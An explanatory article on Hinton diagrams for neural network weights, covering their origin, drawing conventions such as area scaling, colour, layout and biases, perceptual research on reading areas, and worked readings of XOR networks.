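# Hinton diagrams: reading what a small neural network has learned from its weights

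## What a Hinton diagram shows and where it came from

A Hinton diagram shows the connection weights in an artificial neural network as a grid of squares, one for each weight. The area of a square shows the size of the weight and its colour shows the sign, usually white for positive and black for negative on a grey background. The diagram is named after Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who was publishing such pictures with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski by 1984. Training changes a network's weights, and people who train small networks use the diagram to see them all at once.

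### Units, weights and biases

A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each unit has an activity level, a number that it passes on to other units. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies this number on its way to the receiving unit. Activity in the sender pushes the receiver's activity up if the weight is positive (excitation) and down if it is negative (inhibition). A weight of zero has no effect.

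The receiving unit adds up whatever arrives. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of ways to train such networks, wrote the total input to unit j as

x_j = −θ_j + Σ_i y_i w_ji

where y_i is the activity of unit i, w_ji is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and θ_j is the threshold of unit j, the amount that the incoming sum must exceed before the total turns positive. It is often handier to work with the bias, which is the same number with the opposite sign: a constant that the unit adds to its input. One can treat the bias as the weight on an extra connection from an imaginary unit whose activity is always 1. Training then adjusts it like any other weight, and a diagram can give it a square like any other.

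A logistic unit converts its total input, x, into an activity, y, using the logistic function, y = 1/(1 + e^−x), a smoothed version of a step from 0 to 1. A total input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, an input of 2 gives 0.88 and an input of −2 gives 0.12. The curve flattens at both ends, so a small increase in input raises the activity noticeably when it is near 0.5 but hardly at all when it is already close to 0 or 1.

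Input units take their values from outside the network, and output units give its answer. All other units are hidden units, and a row of them between input and output is a hidden layer. The training examples specify the inputs and the correct outputs but not what the hidden units should do. The learning procedure determines that, so people look at the hidden units' weights after training to try to work out what the units do.

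### A small matrix and its picture

Take a toy network with three inputs, each either 1 or 0, for rain, wind and sun. It has two logistic output units, one for taking an umbrella and one for taking sunglasses, and no hidden layer. Suppose that its weights are these:

| | rain | wind | sun | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 4 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| sunglasses | −1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The Hinton diagram has the same two rows and four columns. The umbrella row has a large white square under rain, an equally large black one under wind, only the grey background under sun, and a medium black square, half the area of the large ones, under bias. The sunglasses row has a small black square under rain, no square under wind, a large white square under sun, and another medium black square under bias. The small square has a quarter of the area of the large ones, so it is half as wide.

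Someone who knows the convention can read the umbrella row at a glance as "rain without wind", and calculating the activities confirms this. Rain alone gives a total input of 4 − 2 = 2 and an activity of 0.88. Adding wind lowers the total to −2 and the activity to 0.12. Without the bias, shown as a black square, the unit would have an activity of 0.5 when all the inputs are zero. In the other row, sun alone gives an activity of 0.88. Adding rain, which has a small black square, lowers the total to 1 and the activity to 0.73, still above 0.5.

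Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, state the general rule behind such readings: a unit responds most strongly to inputs that fall on its excitatory connections and avoid its inhibitory ones. They call the set of inputs that feed a unit its "receptive field". They were describing networks without a hidden layer, where each output unit acts on its own and one row of squares shows all its incoming weights. A network with a hidden layer needs a second grid for the weights from the hidden units to the outputs, and the reader has to combine the two.

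### Knowledge in the connections

The diagram belongs to connectionism, a school of cognitive science and artificial intelligence that models thinking with networks of simple units. *Learning Semantic Features* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1984) described connectionism's central idea as the representation of knowledge by the strengths of the connections. Hinton later stated more precisely that all the long-term knowledge in such a network lies either in where the connections are or in their weights, while the activities of the units normally hold only what is happening at the moment.

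In a network with a fixed layout, the weights and biases are, more or less by construction, the only things that distinguish the trained network from an untrained copy. A picture of every weight therefore shows everything the network has learned, except for the precision lost in judging the size of a square by eye.

The hope behind a Hinton diagram is that a person can recognise what a network has learned by looking at the squares. It is safe to say that the knowledge is in the weights, but much less safe to say that it is there in a form a person would recognise. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) contrasts two ways for a network to represent a concept. In a local representation, one unit or a few stand for the concept, and knowledge about it sits in particular connections. In a distributed representation, the concept is a pattern of activity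 over many units, and the knowledge is diffuse. Hinton also noted that a person may be able to choose the weights of a local representation by hand, since each one usually stands for a relationship that makes sense by itself, whereas with distributed representations this can be very hard. Weights that are hard to set by hand are presumably also hard to read by eye.

### The first diagrams

A Hinton diagram already appears in the 1984 paper, though not under that name. Hinton and Sejnowski imagined a world in which objects always occur in pairs, one from the letters A to H and one from S to Z. If the first object is from A to D, the second is from S to V with probability 0.9. If the first is from E to H, the second is from W to Z with the same probability. All the objects are equally common, so seeing a letter without its partner doesn't reveal which half of its set it belongs to. There are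 2^8 = 256 ways to pick a subset of eight objects, and the network had to find a useful subset for each set.

The network was a Boltzmann machine with sixteen visible units, one per letter, and two hidden units. In a Boltzmann machine, units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their total input, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. All the weights started at zero. After training on 5,000 pairs, one hidden unit detected whether the first object was among A to D, the other detected whether the second was among W to Z, and the two inhibited each other. This roughly matches the rule of the imaginary world, in which the two groups seldom occur together.

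The figure shows each unit as a grey region. White and black rectangles within the region stand for the unit's connections, and each rectangle's position in the region matches the other unit's position in the whole diagram. Units never connect to themselves, so each region has one free place, which Hinton and Sejnowski used for the unit's threshold. A positive threshold is black because it pushes the unit towards "off", as a black connection does. Where a whole group of places is bare grey, no connections exist. Seeing these gaps is useful if part of a network's knowledge lies in where its connections are.

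A year later Ackley and colleagues used the same layout and described it as "recursive notation". Their example has ten units in rows of four, two and four, trained on an "encoder" task in which the two middle units must carry a message between the outer rows. Each unit is a shaded box containing a miniature map of the entire network. To find the weight between two units, one looks in the first unit's box at the second unit's position. For instance, the black square in the top right corner of the first box shows the weight of −30 between the first and fourth units of the top row. The same square appears in the top left corner of the fourth unit's box. The free place in each box now holds the bias instead of the threshold, so white means positive there too.

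The notation draws each of the network's 28 connections twice. This makes sense when weights are symmetric, because each unit's box then shows every weight that affects it. In a feed-forward network, signals run only from input towards output, so the two ends of a connection play different roles. A plain grid with a row for each receiving unit shows each weight once, as in the toy example above.

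Hinton and Sejnowski moved some way towards a simpler layout in their chapter on Boltzmann machines in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume collection on connectionist models. The network's input is a row of eight units and a second row that copies the first, either unshifted or shifted one place to the left or right, and its task is to identify which. The figure has one box for each of the 24 hidden units and none for the other units. Each box shows the unit's threshold, its three weights to the output units and its sixteen weights to the two input rows, for a total of 480 numbers across the figure.

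According to the caption, the hidden unit in the top-left box responds best when the fourth unit of the first row and the fifth unit of the second are both on, and it supports the answer "shift right". Its negative weights make it less likely to turn on when something else would explain why those two inputs are active. Most of the other hidden units had also specialised in one stretch of the rows, while five seemed to be doing very little.

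The same chapter argues that the size of a square shows how much that weight matters to the network's model of its task. During this run, every weight shrank by 0.05 per cent of its own magnitude after each round of training, a procedure known as weight decay. A weight therefore stays large only if the learning procedure keeps pushing it back up. Without decay the inference is weaker, because nothing shrinks a large weight that has stopped being useful.

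### The name

The name was in print by 1988, when Qian and Sejnowski's *Predicting the Secondary Structure of Globular Proteins Using Neural Network Models* included "a graphical representation of these weights, called a Hinton diagram". The wording suggests that people were already using the term, perhaps only in conversation, and an earlier printed use may well exist. There is no good evidence for who coined it.

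In 1989 Wejchert and Tesauro still put "Hinton diagrams" in quotation marks in *Neural Network Visualization*, citing the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They worked at IBM on graphics for watching networks learn, and they objected that the data in a Hinton diagram may be only indirectly related to the network's structure and that the diagram is poor at showing change over time. Their own "bond diagram" draws units as circles and weights as triangles or lines pointing from one unit to another, with length showing magnitude. Their first objection applies better to a plain grid than to the 1985 layout, where each square's position in its box matches the connected unit's position in the network.

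Bremner, Gotts and Denham published a methods paper on the diagram in 1994. The diagram also became a standard feature of software. The *Weight Display* page in the manual for the neural network simulator SNNS describes a window that, on black-and-white screens, shows the weights as squares of varying size "in a Hinton diagram". On colour screens, the program instead drew squares of one size and varied their colour, which the manual calls a "WV-diagram". The distinction is worth keeping because a grid of equal cells in different colours is a heat map, in which the reader judges magnitude by shade rather than area.

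### Small networks and inputs with names

"Small" here means a network with about ten to a few thousand weights. The smallest is the 2-2-1 network, which has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with six weights and three biases. The 1985 encoder has 28 weights and ten biases. Wejchert and Tesauro could animate networks of up to about 30 weights on their ordinary workstation, and they were already looking for other techniques for networks with tens of thousands.

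Qian and Sejnowski's diagram is towards the upper end. Their network takes thirteen consecutive amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, as input and predicts which of three local shapes the chain takes at the middle one: helix, sheet or coil. Each position has 21 input units, one for each of the twenty amino acids and one for the gap between proteins. With three outputs and no hidden layer, that makes 13 × 21 × 3 = 819 weights. They also trained a version with 40 hidden units, which by the same arithmetic has 11,040 weights, but the diagram shows the smaller network. The smaller network was almost as accurate, with 62.5 per cent of its predictions correct on unfamiliar proteins against 62.7 per cent for the larger one.

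The 819 squares are readable because each one's place in the diagram has a meaning. The rows are amino acids, the columns are positions in the window, and there is a block for each shape. A black square in the helix block means that this amino acid, at this position, counts against a helix. Qian and Sejnowski could read off that proline is a strong breaker of helices and that alanine, leucine and methionine are strong formers, which a biochemist can compare with what is known about those molecules. If the labels were replaced with the numbers 1 to 273, the squares would look the same, but nobody could tell from them what the network had learned about proteins.

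Knowing what a unit represents is not always enough to interpret its weights. Hinton gave the example of recognising an object that may be either black or white. The brightness of any single pixel is then no direct evidence that the object is present, so the weight from that pixel is meaningful only in combination with others. Hidden units are even harder to interpret because they have no labels. In the network that detects shifts, one could still say what a hidden unit did because all its connections were to labelled units. Two particular inputs turned it on, and it supported an output called "shift right".

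## Drawing the diagram: size, sign, scale and layout

Someone who reads "rain without wind" off a row of squares assumes the diagram follows the usual conventions for size, colour and position. Software doesn't always follow them, and a difference of a few characters in the code can change what a reader concludes. It is therefore worth knowing the procedure well enough to check it.

### From a weight to a square

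Give each weight a cell one unit wide, and let w_max be the largest absolute value among the weights. In the middle of each cell, draw a square with

side = √(|w| / w_max)

and colour it white or black according to the sign of w. If w is zero, leave the cell bare. The area is the side squared, |w| / w_max, so the largest weight fills its cell and a weight half as large covers half of one. Warde-Farley (2010), in *A function for drawing Hinton diagrams with matplotlib*, used this rule in a short Python program modelled on MATLAB code that Hinton had supplied, so it is presumably close to Hinton's own.

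Mistakes tend to come from the square root. Take two weights, 1 and 4, with w_max = 4. The weight of 4 fills its cell whichever rule one uses, but the other square varies a lot:

| Rule | Side of the square for 1 | Its area | Area for 4 compared with area for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| area proportional to the weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 times |
| side proportional to the weight | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 16 times |
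| area proportional to the weight's square root | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2 times |

The second rule makes it look as if only a few connections matter, while the third makes most of them look fairly important. The difference is greater for a weight of 0.04, a hundredth of the maximum. In a cell 20 pixels wide, its square is 2 pixels wide under the first rule, a fifth of a pixel under the second, which is too small to see, and about 6 pixels under the third.

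Reading a diagram by the wrong rule can even reverse the conclusion. In the toy network, the sunglasses unit has a weight of 4 from sun, a weight of −1 from rain and a bias of −2, so its activity in sun and rain together is 0.73. If the diagram follows the square-root rule, a reader who judges the weights by area would take the −1 for −2 and the −2 for about −2.8. The total would then be −0.8 and the activity 0.30, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the network's output means no sunglasses. If the sides were proportional to the weights, the same reader would get an activity of 0.94.

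The first rule is customary, but it also has the advantage that areas add up in the same way as weights. When all the inputs are 1, a unit's total input is proportional to the white area in its row minus the black area, including the bias. A hundred weights of 0.04 cover the same area as one weight of 4, and together they can contribute as much to the total input.

*XOR* (cybertronai, 2026) reproduces a classic experiment in which a 2-2-1 network learns to give 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. It describes the area of each square in its diagram as proportional to √|w|, so a weight four times as large as another would get only twice the area. "Area" may be a slip for "side", since the usual code takes a square root and names the result "size".

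Some people choose such a rule on purpose. MathWorks' MATLAB function *plotwb* has a setting called "root". Its default value of 2 makes area proportional to the weight, and larger values magnify the small squares. The description fits a side of (|w| / w_max)^(1/root), so a root of 4 would give the third rule in the table. A larger root is useful for checking whether the small weights have any pattern, provided the caption states the root.

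### What counts as the largest weight

Most networks have more than one layer of weights, so whoever draws the diagram has to decide whether w_max is the largest weight in the network or in each layer. The R package gghinton offers both options and scales each panel of a figure separately by default, according to its manual, *Hinton Diagrams for 'ggplot2'* (Foster, 2026).

Suppose the largest weight into the hidden units is 2 and the largest into the output is 20. With separate scales, both squares fill their cells, and readers could easily think the weights are equal. With one scale, the square for the 2 covers a tenth of its cell, and the square for a hidden-layer weight of 0.2 is only a tenth as wide as its cell. One scale is better for comparing layers, while separate scales are better for seeing the pattern within a layer. In either case, the figure should give w_max as a number, because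 the squares show only ratios.

Even when all the squares are drawn to a single scale, a larger square doesn't always mean a larger effect, because the effect also depends on how active the sending unit is. If an input can reach 100, a weight of 0.05 on it can contribute 5, as much as a weight of 5 on a unit whose activity never exceeds 1. Squares are comparable when the sending units have similar ranges, which is one reason to rescale the inputs before training.

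The example code in *Hinton diagrams*, part of the documentation for Python's main plotting library, Matplotlib, rounds w_max up to a power of two. If the largest weight is 4, w_max is 4, but if the largest is 4.1, w_max is 8. The largest square in a diagram may therefore cover anything from just over half of its cell to all of it. Networks with largest weights of 4.1 and 7.9 share a scale, so readers can compare their diagrams directly. When the largest weights are 3.9 and 4.1, the scales differ. The 3.9 covers 98 per cent of its cell and the 4.1 only 51 per cent, so the larger weight looks about half the size.

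Setting the function's max_weight argument by hand avoids this, and it is essential for comparing training runs or successive moments in one run. But if a weight exceeds the chosen maximum, its square in Matplotlib's example spills over the neighbouring cells, which is ugly but easy to notice. An older version on the SciPy Cookbook website (Spacek, 2009) stops every square at the edge of its cell, so all the weights above the maximum look the same.

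Matplotlib's example also outlines each square in its fill colour. The outline is equally thick on every square, so it enlarges the small ones proportionally more. This code colours zero weights black and may leave a dot for them, whereas the Cookbook version skips them.

### Which colour is positive

The usual colours are a convention, and some software reverses them or uses others. The simulator SNNS, for example, draws positive weights as filled squares and negative ones as empty frames, according to its 1995 *Weight Display* page. A reader who expects solid black to mean "negative" would get every sign wrong and think the umbrella unit responds to wind without rain.

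Colour conventions also differ. Red means positive in cybertronai's diagram but negative in SNNS's colour display, which uses green for positive. About the only way to avoid confusion is to state the convention in the caption.

The colours in gghinton can also mislead readers. If the data contain no negative values, the package draws the squares in black and omits the grey background, and according to Foster it checks for negative values panel by panel. In a figure with one panel per layer, a layer with only positive weights would therefore appear in black next to a layer where black means negative, and only the missing background would indicate the difference.

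### Rows, columns and biases

SNNS uses the same arrangement as the toy example, with the numbers of the source units along the top and those of the target units down the sides. Matplotlib's example draws the rows of the matrix as columns. Its central loop begins "for (x, y), w in np.ndenumerate(matrix)" and places each square x steps across and y steps down. NumPy, the Python library that handles the matrix, gives the row number first, so x is the row number and the first row of the matrix becomes the left-hand column of the picture.

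The Cookbook version looks up W[y, x] instead, which keeps rows as rows. The swap dates back at least to Matplotlib 1.1.1, since Debian's archived copy of *hinton_demo.py* from that version has the same loop as the current example. Perhaps nobody minded because the current example draws a 20 × 20 matrix of random numbers, which looks much the same with its rows and columns swapped.

In the toy network, swapping rows and columns is easy to spot because two rows of four become four rows of two. But a 2-2-1 network has a 2 × 2 matrix of weights into its hidden units, which has the same shape after the swap. Suppose the first hidden unit has weights of 5 and 5 from the two inputs and the second has −5 and −5. Either input excites the first unit and inhibits the second. After the swap, both units seem to have weights of 5 from the first input and −5 from the second, so both appear to detect the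 first input without the second.

Passing the transposed matrix, `matrix.T`, fixes this. Some libraries don't need the fix because they store weights with the receiving units as columns, so the two reversals cancel out. The quickest way to check a drawing function is to test it on a matrix with two rows, three columns and one large entry in a known place.

Labels can be wrong even when the layout is right. The gghinton package puts the first row at the top, but its plotting system numbers rows from the bottom up, so the package's examples reverse the list of row names before attaching it. Without this step, the top row gets the bottom row's name. Matplotlib's example removes the axis marks, so the user has to add the names back.

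The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so one can sort their rows to make a pattern easier to see, for instance by grouping the units that excite the output. The columns of the next layer's matrix must then follow the same order, or the reader will match one hidden unit's incoming weights with another's outgoing weight.

A Hinton diagram can also include biases. Without them, two units that compute quite different functions can look alike. MathWorks' function draws biases, and cybertronai's diagram includes all nine parameters of its network. Matplotlib's example draws only the matrix it is given, and most libraries store biases separately from weights, so the biases are missing unless someone adds them as an extra column.

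Finally, a Hinton diagram can be drawn as a flat matrix for each layer or as a small map for each unit, as Hinton and Sejnowski did. *Preliminary Research*, a project report from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, reproduces an example of the second kind from a survey of network visualisation. Craven and Shavlik (1992) published a version of that survey as *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*. The example shows a 2-2-1 network, with a three-level box for each hidden or output unit. The bottom level shows weights from the inputs, the middle level shows weights to or from hidden units, and the top level shows weights to the output.

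This layout takes eight squares to show six weights, because both hidden-to-output weights appear twice. But it puts everything about a hidden unit in one place, including what turns it on and how it then affects the output. With flat matrices, the reader has to look in another grid to find the effect on the output. Maps also suit inputs with a spatial arrangement, such as the pixels of an image, because each map can keep that arrangement. According to the WPI report, maps show what each unit does but make it hard to see how the units work together.

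### Squares or colours

The usual alternative is a heat map. gghinton's *Why Hinton Diagrams?* argues that heat maps are the wrong tool for weights because colour scales are hard to choose (especially for colour-blind readers), weights near zero blend together, and it is hard to tell from two shades whether 0.35 is more than twice 0.16. The argument relies on a ranking, said to be the consensus of perception research, that puts area third for judging magnitude and colour saturation last. The package's introduction on CRAN, *Hinton diagrams for ggplot2*, goes further, asserting that people compare areas accurately.

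The WPI report makes the opposite criticism, that people misjudge areas more than lengths or angles. It is not clear whether this objection comes from Craven and Shavlik or from the report itself. The two positions are compatible, because the first compares area with colour and the second compares it with length. The experiments support the criticism of area fairly well but provide little evidence about colour.

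The ranking comes mainly from Cleveland and McGill's *Graphical Perception* (1984). In each of two experiments, they analysed 51 people's estimates of what percentage a smaller quantity was of a larger one. Average errors for lengths were 1.4 to 2.5 times those for positions along a common scale, and errors for angles were about twice those for positions. They ranked area fourth out of six and shading and colour saturation sixth, but these rankings were hypotheses drawn partly from earlier psychophysics, and neither experiment tested them. They also ranked angle above area, whereas the gghinton version ranks area above angle.

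Part of the problem with area is a consistent bias. Psychologists often describe perceived magnitude with a power law, p = k·a^α, where a is the actual magnitude, p is the perceived one and k is a constant. If α is 1, ratios look as they should. Cleveland and McGill report that it tends to be near 1 for length and lower for area. *Perceptual Guidelines for Creating Rectangular Treemaps*, a study of charts made of nested rectangles, cites a value of about 0.7 for area, and University of Washington's *CSE442 Perception* slides include 0.87 from work on maps. At those values, a square with four times the area of another looks only about 2.6 or 3.3 times as large. (Someone who compared only the sides would see a factor of 2.)

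Cleveland and McGill advise against corrections like exaggerating the large squares, partly because α varies from person to person.

Two years later, Cleveland and McGill tested area directly in *An experiment in graphical perception*. They had 127 people make 210 judgements each, including judgements of the areas of circles and irregular blobs. People judged position most accurately, then length, then angle and slope, and area least accurately. Accuracy fell with distance, particularly for area. When the two shapes were 195 mm apart rather than 65 or 130 mm, the larger errors grew by about 2.6 percentage points. This counts against another claim in the gghinton article, that areas are easy to compare across a matrix even when the entries are not adjacent.

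Squares may be an especially poor choice of shape. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated part of the 1984 work with online participants and added circles and rectangles. People judged the two shapes about equally well, but they compared rectangles least accurately when both were squares. Heer and Bostock suggest that people use side lengths as a shortcut for judging area, which would mislead them most with squares. The treemap study confirmed the result with 2,600 further judgements. Its typical error, converted from a logarithmic measure, was about 8 percentage points for two squares and 6 for the best pair of shapes.

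An error of 8 points would undermine gghinton's own example. The weight 0.16 is 46 per cent of 0.35, and a reader who may be off by that much can't reliably tell 46 per cent from 50. The squares probably show the ratio better than two shades of blue would, but still not clearly enough for readers to make that distinction reliably.

It is hard to say how much better. McColeman, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, knew of no measurements of how well people judge ratios from lightness, although they too expected large errors. They tested a different task, in which 49 people saw two, four or eight values for three-quarters of a second and then reproduced them from memory, and the old ranking did not hold. With four values, their model gave an 86 per cent probability that lightness produced less bias than the area of circles, but area produced more consistent answers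 and the overall errors were almost equal. This is weak evidence for heat maps, because different people did the lightness and area tests and the task is quite different from studying a weight matrix at leisure. It is better evidence that a ranking for comparing two values needn't apply to a whole grid.

Using colour only for the sign seems safe. In a pilot with 2,400 judgements, the treemap study found no evidence that a rectangle's lightness affected how people judged its area, although none of the rectangles was black.

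Bars would be better than squares or colours if accuracy were all that mattered. The same study found that people compared individual values more accurately with bars than with nested rectangles in charts of 512 to 2,048 values, but the advantage vanished at about 4,000, when the bars had become very thin. For a network with nine parameters, a table of numbers would be more accurate still. Cleveland and McGill similarly argue that the strength of graphs is in showing patterns rather than precise values. In a Hinton diagram each square stays in its place in the matrix, so a reader can see at once which connections are strong, negative or missing, and an error of 8 points seldom matters for that purpose.

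Heat maps work better when the matrix is large. The gghinton article recommends other displays above about 50 × 50, or 2,500 weights. In a window 400 pixels wide, SNNS's initial size, 50 columns leave 8 pixels per cell, and a weight one hundredth of the maximum would get a square less than a pixel wide. A heat map can fill the whole cell whatever the weight. McColeman and colleagues also cite studies in which people judged the average of a group of values at least as well from colour as from position, so a heat map may suit someone who wants to compare whole blocks of weights.

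### Software that still draws them

Matplotlib has no function for drawing Hinton diagrams, but its gallery includes example code that users can copy and edit to correct the axes and the scale. Another Python package, mpltools, includes a function, and its page, *Hinton diagram*, describes a faster way to draw the squares. For R, Foster published version 0.1.0 of gghinton on 1 April 2026. It needs coord_fixed() for the squares to come out square. MathWorks introduced plotwb in 2010 but plans to remove it in a future release of its MATLAB toolbox, and advises users to switch to its newer type of network object.

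## Reading an XOR network weight by weight

One row of squares was enough to read the umbrella unit, because nothing came between its inputs and its output. The classic task that needs a hidden unit is XOR, short for "exclusive or". The output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Networks that solve XOR can be so small that a reader can check every step of an interpretation with a pocket calculator.

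### Why one unit is not enough

Take a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, and count it as on when its total input is positive. For a logistic unit, that means an activity above 0.5. To compute XOR, the unit would have to satisfy four conditions, one for each row of the table:

b < 0
w₂ + b > 0
w₁ + b > 0
w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no such unit exists. *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a chapter of a Stanford handbook on connectionist models, makes essentially the same argument with a threshold in place of the bias.

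The Hinton diagram also shows the contradiction. The unit would need a black bias square to keep it off when both inputs are 0, and a larger white square for each weight so that either input alone could turn it on. But the two white squares together would then outweigh the black one by even more, so the unit would wrongly come on when both inputs are 1.

Geometrically, the four input patterns are the corners of a square, and a single unit can only divide the square along a straight line, with "on" on one side and "off" on the other. XOR's 1s are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the 0s. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, goes through all 16 functions of two binary inputs and finds that a single unit can compute every one except XOR and its complement, which is 1 when the inputs are equal.

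*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) points out that a third input would solve the problem if it were 1 only when the other two are both 1. A unit with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5 would then have a total input of −0.5 when no input is on, 0.5 when only one of the original inputs is on, and −0.5 when all three are on. Since the network receives only the two original inputs, a hidden unit has to compute the third. In the paper's small hand-built network, the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives the hidden unit's activity, and it also receives the two original inputs through skip connections, which run directly from the inputs to the output.

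### The network that training produced

Rumelhart and colleagues then trained a network with the same layout by backpropagation, which works out how the error depends on each weight and changes the weights to reduce it. After 558 sweeps through the four patterns, it had these weights and biases:

| | input 1 | input 2 | hidden unit | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit | −6.4 | −6.4 | | 2.2 |
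| output | −4.2 | −4.2 | −9.4 | 6.3 |

The output bias of 6.3 is clear in the 1985 report version of the chapter, *Learning Internal Representations*, but in a scan of that report the first digit of the hidden bias has faded, leaving only ".2". The arithmetic supports 2.2. A bias of 1.2 would give an output of 0.28 when both inputs are 0, well above the training target of 0.1, and 3.2 would also fit the targets less well. (The 558 sweeps belong to this network with one hidden unit, although cybertronai attributes them to a 2-2-1 network.)

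The Hinton diagram has two rows, both drawn on the same scale with w_max = 9.4. The hidden unit's row has two black squares, each covering 68 per cent of its cell. Next come an empty cell, because the unit has no connection to itself, and a white square for the bias, covering 23 per cent. In the output row, the two black squares for the inputs cover 45 per cent each, the black square for the hidden unit fills its cell, and the white square for the bias covers 67 per cent.

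Five of the seven squares are black, and the two white ones are the positive biases. A unit with a positive bias is on unless something turns it off. In the hidden unit's row, each black square is much larger than the white one, so one active input is enough to turn the unit off. The hidden unit is therefore on only when both inputs are off.

The output unit is also on by default. The hidden unit's black square is larger than the output bias's square, so the output turns off when the hidden unit is on, which happens when both inputs are 0. The two skip connections are strong enough to overcome the bias only together, so the output is also off when both inputs are on. It is on when exactly one input is on. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the network in the same way.

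The calculation agrees:

| Inputs | Hidden total | Hidden activity | Output total | Output activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 6.3 − 8.46 = −2.16 | 0.10 |
| 01 or 10 | −4.2 | 0.015 | 6.3 − 4.2 − 0.14 = 1.96 | 0.88 |
| 11 | −10.6 | 0.00002 | 6.3 − 8.4 − 0.00 = −2.10 | 0.11 |

The outputs don't reach 0 or 1 because a logistic unit would need infinitely large weights to do so. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore typically trained towards 0.1 and 0.9, and this network's outputs are close to those values.

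The table also shows why the largest square isn't always the most important one. The weight of −9.4 contributes −8.46 when both inputs are 0, but almost nothing for other inputs, because they leave the hidden unit nearly off. When both inputs are 1, the weights drawn as the two medium squares determine the output. One can test this by removing the hidden unit, which should make the network wrong only when both inputs are 0.

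Rumelhart and colleagues call the trained network "a sort of mirror image" of the one they built by hand, and one can make this comparison fairly exact. XOR has the same output when both inputs are flipped, 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. Rewriting the hand-built network for flipped inputs gives a hidden unit with weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, and an output unit with skip weights of −1 and −1, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit and a bias of 1.5. Every sign matches the trained network. Multiplying the output row by 4.2 gives −4.2, −4.2, −8.4 and 6.3, which differs from the trained row only in the weight from the hidden unit.

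### What disappears with the biases

The reading began with the biases, but most drawings of networks don't show the bias units, according to Tveter's *The Backprop Algorithm* (1995). Older versions of MATLAB had separate functions for drawing Hinton diagrams with and without biases. The one described in the help page *Hinton graph of weight matrix* takes only the weights, while the one in Neural Network Toolbox's *Hinton graph of weight matrix and bias vector* (2005) takes both.

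Without biases, the diagram of the 1986 network consists of five black squares, meaning that every connection is inhibitory. If both biases were zero, the output unit's total input could never be positive, so its activity could never exceed 0.5. A reader might reasonably conclude that the network had failed to learn.

Guessing that there must be positive biases somewhere doesn't help much, because their sizes matter. Keep the five weights and the output bias of 6.3, but raise the hidden bias from 2.2 to 8.6:

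| Inputs | Hidden activity | Output with hidden bias 8.6 | Output with hidden bias 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9998 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.015 | 0.096 | 0.11 |

The output now stays below 0.1 for every input. One active input no longer overcomes the hidden bias, so the hidden unit now detects "not both inputs on" instead of "neither input on". It therefore turns the output off in the two cases where it should be on. The diagrams of the two networks are identical if they leave out the biases. When the biases are included and both diagrams use the same scale, the change is easy to see, because the white square for the hidden unit's bias grows from 23 to 91 per cent of its cell.

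### A network built from OR, NAND and AND

The 2-2-1 network has no skip connections, so the inputs affect the output unit only through the two hidden units. Bland gives a simple set of weights for this network, from one of the 16 classes of XOR solution he counts. One hidden unit computes NAND ("not both"), the other computes OR ("at least one"), and the output unit computes AND ("both") on their activities. The hidden units are both on only when exactly one input is 1, so the network computes XOR.

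Bland gives thresholds of −1.5 for the NAND unit, 0.5 for the OR unit and 1.5 for the output unit. They have to change sign to become biases:

| | input 1 | input 2 | NAND unit | OR unit | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND unit | −1 | −1 | | | 1.5 |
| OR unit | 1 | 1 | | | −0.5 |
| output | | | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |

The conversion is easy to forget, because Bland treats each threshold as the weight from an extra unit whose activity is always −1. If his numbers were drawn unchanged, the NAND unit's threshold would appear as a black square of magnitude 1.5 and the other two thresholds as white squares. A reader who took these squares for biases would conclude that the NAND unit is never on, the OR unit is always on, and the output is always 1.

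With the biases converted, the first row has two black squares for the inputs and a larger white one for the bias. Each black square is smaller than the bias, but together they exceed it, so the NAND unit turns off only when both inputs are on. The second row has two white squares and a black bias square half the size of either, so either input turns the OR unit on. The output row has two white squares and a black bias square that is larger than either but smaller than the two combined, so the output unit turns on only when both hidden units are on.

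Bland first uses step units, which are either fully on or fully off, and the totals are then easy to work out:

| Inputs | NAND unit | OR unit | Output total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | on | off | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | on | on | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | off | on | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

The biases need even closer reading in this network, because their colours aren't enough to show what it computes. If the NAND unit's bias changes from 1.5 to 0.5, the OR unit's from −0.5 to −1.5, and the output unit's from −1.5 to −0.5, every square keeps its colour and the weights stay the same. But the first hidden unit now detects when neither input is on, the second detects when both are on, and the output comes on if either hidden unit does. The network now gives 1 when the inputs are equal, which is the opposite of XOR.

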